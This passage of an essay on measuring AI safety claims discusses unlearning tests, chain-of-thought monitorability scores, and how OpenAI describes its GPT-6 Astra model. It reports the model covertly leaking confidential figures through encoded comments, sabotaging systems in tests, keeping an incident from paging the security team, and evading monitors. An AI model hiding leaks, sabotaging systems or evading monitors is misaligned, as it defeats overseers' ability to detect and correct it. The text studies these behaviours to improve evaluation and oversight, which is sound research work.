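The right measure depends on how people will use the claim. Suppose a company keeps a model on its own servers and says users can't extract hazardous knowledge from it. Users can only send prompts, so the company needs evidence about what prompts can extract, including translations, rewordings and deliberate attacks. Average accuracy on a fixed set of questions is poor evidence, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

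OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a suitable scoring method, although it uses the method for refusals, not unlearning. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The result depends heavily on n. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

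If the company releases the weights, it can't take them back, so it has to claim that the knowledge is absent, or at least that recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Testing this claim requires several kinds of further training and a control model. After RMU, Doshi and Stickland's best prompt recovered little of their Llama model's accuracy on biology questions, which is fairly reassuring for a hosted model. But further training recovered all of it, which rules out a claim that the knowledge was removed.

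Some hosted models belong partly in the second category. Customers who can fine-tune a model through the company's servers may be able to restore the knowledge without having the weights. Someone may also steal the weights, and OpenAI lists encryption of saved model versions among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra.

### Monitoring does not need complete faithfulness

If the purpose is to catch misconduct by reading a model's reasoning, the relevant property is monitorability. Guan and colleagues define this as whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. In their example, a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it has memorised the answer. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but a monitor that has also memorised the answer can follow it without difficulty. They consider complete faithfulness too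 strict a requirement for this purpose, and hard or impossible to measure.

Conversely, according to Young's summary, Meek and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning. For example, an otherwise accurate account that omits a theft doesn't help a monitor looking for theft.

Monitorability depends on two models, the one that reasons and the one that reads. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the company's tests, argues that ordinary accuracy can't reliably compare models for this reason. It uses a score called g-mean² instead:

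g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent runs that it does not flag. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, their product, g-mean², is 0.72. Accuracy is harder to compare across models because it also depends on how often each model misbehaves. If one model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs and another in 50 of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is 90 percent accurate on the first and 50 percent accurate on the second. The monitor is useless on both models, and its g-mean² is 0 for both.

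OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that its tests are meant to compare monitors as well as the models they watch. A company that improves its monitor between two model releases will therefore see a higher score even if the newer model's reasoning is no clearer. Scoring both models with the same monitor avoids this problem and is another bridging comparison.

An objection to relying on monitorability is that a chain of thought can let a monitor predict an action while concealing the reason for it. This may not matter to a company that only wants to block the action, and monitorability is the right measure for that use. But Guan and colleagues also hope that reading chains of thought will reveal a model's goals and values. For that purpose monitorability is necessary but not enough, because the stated reasons also have to be true.

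### How OpenAI words its claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier OpenAI model. This wording is good because it names the property that matters for oversight, gives a comparison, and doesn't suggest that anyone has measured faithfulness as a whole.

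The system card shows that the direction of the change depends on what the monitor has access to. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the monitor got only the chain of thought or got everything. But Astra scored higher when the monitor got only actions and outputs. The overview's wording is still fair, because OpenAI's production monitor gets everything.

OpenAI also read transcripts to find out which differences were real. In one test, where a model has to leak confidential figures while doing another task, Astra's action-only score was higher because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra was worse at hiding the leak but, as OpenAI notes, no less inclined to hide it. Some of Astra's other gains came from mistakes by the monitor or the grader. On certain health questions, though, its answers did cite the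 planted information more often.

Most of the decline in the chain-of-thought score came from Astra writing less. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The decline is still real, because a monitor has less to read when Astra writes less. The scores not matched for length are therefore more useful for monitoring Astra in ordinary use. The length-matched scores better show whether Astra reveals less in the same amount of text, which it did in two tests.

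The monitor may still account for some of the gap, because OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both models. Sol may follow its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. A second monitor from another developer would test this.

The overview describes the evidence that Astra could evade monitors as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which researchers tell the model to evade them. The system card also reports lower monitorability scores without any such instruction, so a reader of the overview could wrongly conclude that monitorability fell only under adversarial conditions. OpenAI says in one place that it has "not seen evidence" that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and in another that its evaluations indicate Astra can't. Failed attempts to find an ability support only the first, weaker claim. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*,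 an online commentary, calls the claim of inability unjustified, although its author mostly accepts that monitorability fell.

"Evasion" can also be measured in more than one way. In a test where Astra had to sabotage OpenAI's systems secretly, it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw everything, but it sometimes kept the production system from giving the incident the priority that pages the security team. The first result bears on whether the sabotage can be detected, and the second on whether the security team would be alerted to it.

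Lower monitorability also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra takes fewer serious misaligned actions than Sol. The company reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged such actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's, some of the improvement is only apparent. For the true numbers to be equal, a monitor that caught 90 percent of Sol's serious actions would have to catch only 42 percent of Astra's. So large a drop is unlikely, since actions such as deleting data without permission are visible without the chain of thought, but a smaller drop could still explain part of the difference.

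Similar concerns apply to Anthropic's documents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another online commentary, praises the card's candour but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One reason it gives is that the evaluator models mostly come from the same family as the model they test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Rescuing a result by redefining it

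If the right measure depends on the claim, researchers can protect any result by changing the claim afterwards. For example, a team whose model fails a recovery test can say it only meant to suppress the knowledge, and a team whose faithfulness finding fails under a new detector can say the detector measures a different construct.

This is a serious objection, and something close to it happens in practice. In *Lie to Me*, Young predicted that models would acknowledge subtle hints, such as those in metadata or about the grading system, less often than overt ones. He counted the professor's opinion and the model's supposed earlier answer as overt hints, but models acknowledged these two least often. He still calls the prediction partially supported, because the earlier-answer hint had the lowest rate, "as predicted". He had not registered his predictions before the study, but he published the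 rates, so readers can see that the prediction mostly failed.

The best approach is to choose the claim, the measure and the threshold before seeing the scores. Researchers may still narrow a claim after a failed replication, as Rauscher did with the Mozart effect, but the narrower claim is a new hypothesis and needs new data. A threshold is useful only with a measure. OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but it doesn't specify the limit. Even a numerical limit would mean little if OpenAI chose the monitor and the tests after seeing the next model's results.

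Authors should also publish their outputs and judge prompts so that others can fill in the missing cells. Young released both. Guan and colleagues released most of their test sets and the code for their score, but left out tests that use private or restricted data. Lack of access to the chains of thought can also be an obstacle. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for the older GPT-5.5.

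Young recommends that researchers apply at least two detectors and report the range. His range for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 to 94.8 percent. The model would pass a 60 percent threshold under all three detectors. If the threshold were 80 percent, the verdict would depend on the detector, and researchers would have to defend their choice or leave the question open.

A range across detectors can also mislead, because it will be narrow if the detectors are built from the same word patterns, and a single bad detector is enough to make it wide. Researchers therefore need to choose the detectors in advance as well, preferably ones that have done well on cases with known answers. They should report sampling error separately, since the range doesn't include it.

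Some people don't want individual companies to make these choices. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A standard would make it harder for a company to pick a flattering test and would let outsiders compare developers.

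Every standard test eventually stops being useful, because models outgrow it or researchers find faults in it. When a test has to change, the developer can run the same model on the old and new versions and publish both results. OpenAI did this on 22 September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card. It had also added results from its full set of monitorability tests to older models' system cards, so that readers could compare those models with newer ones.
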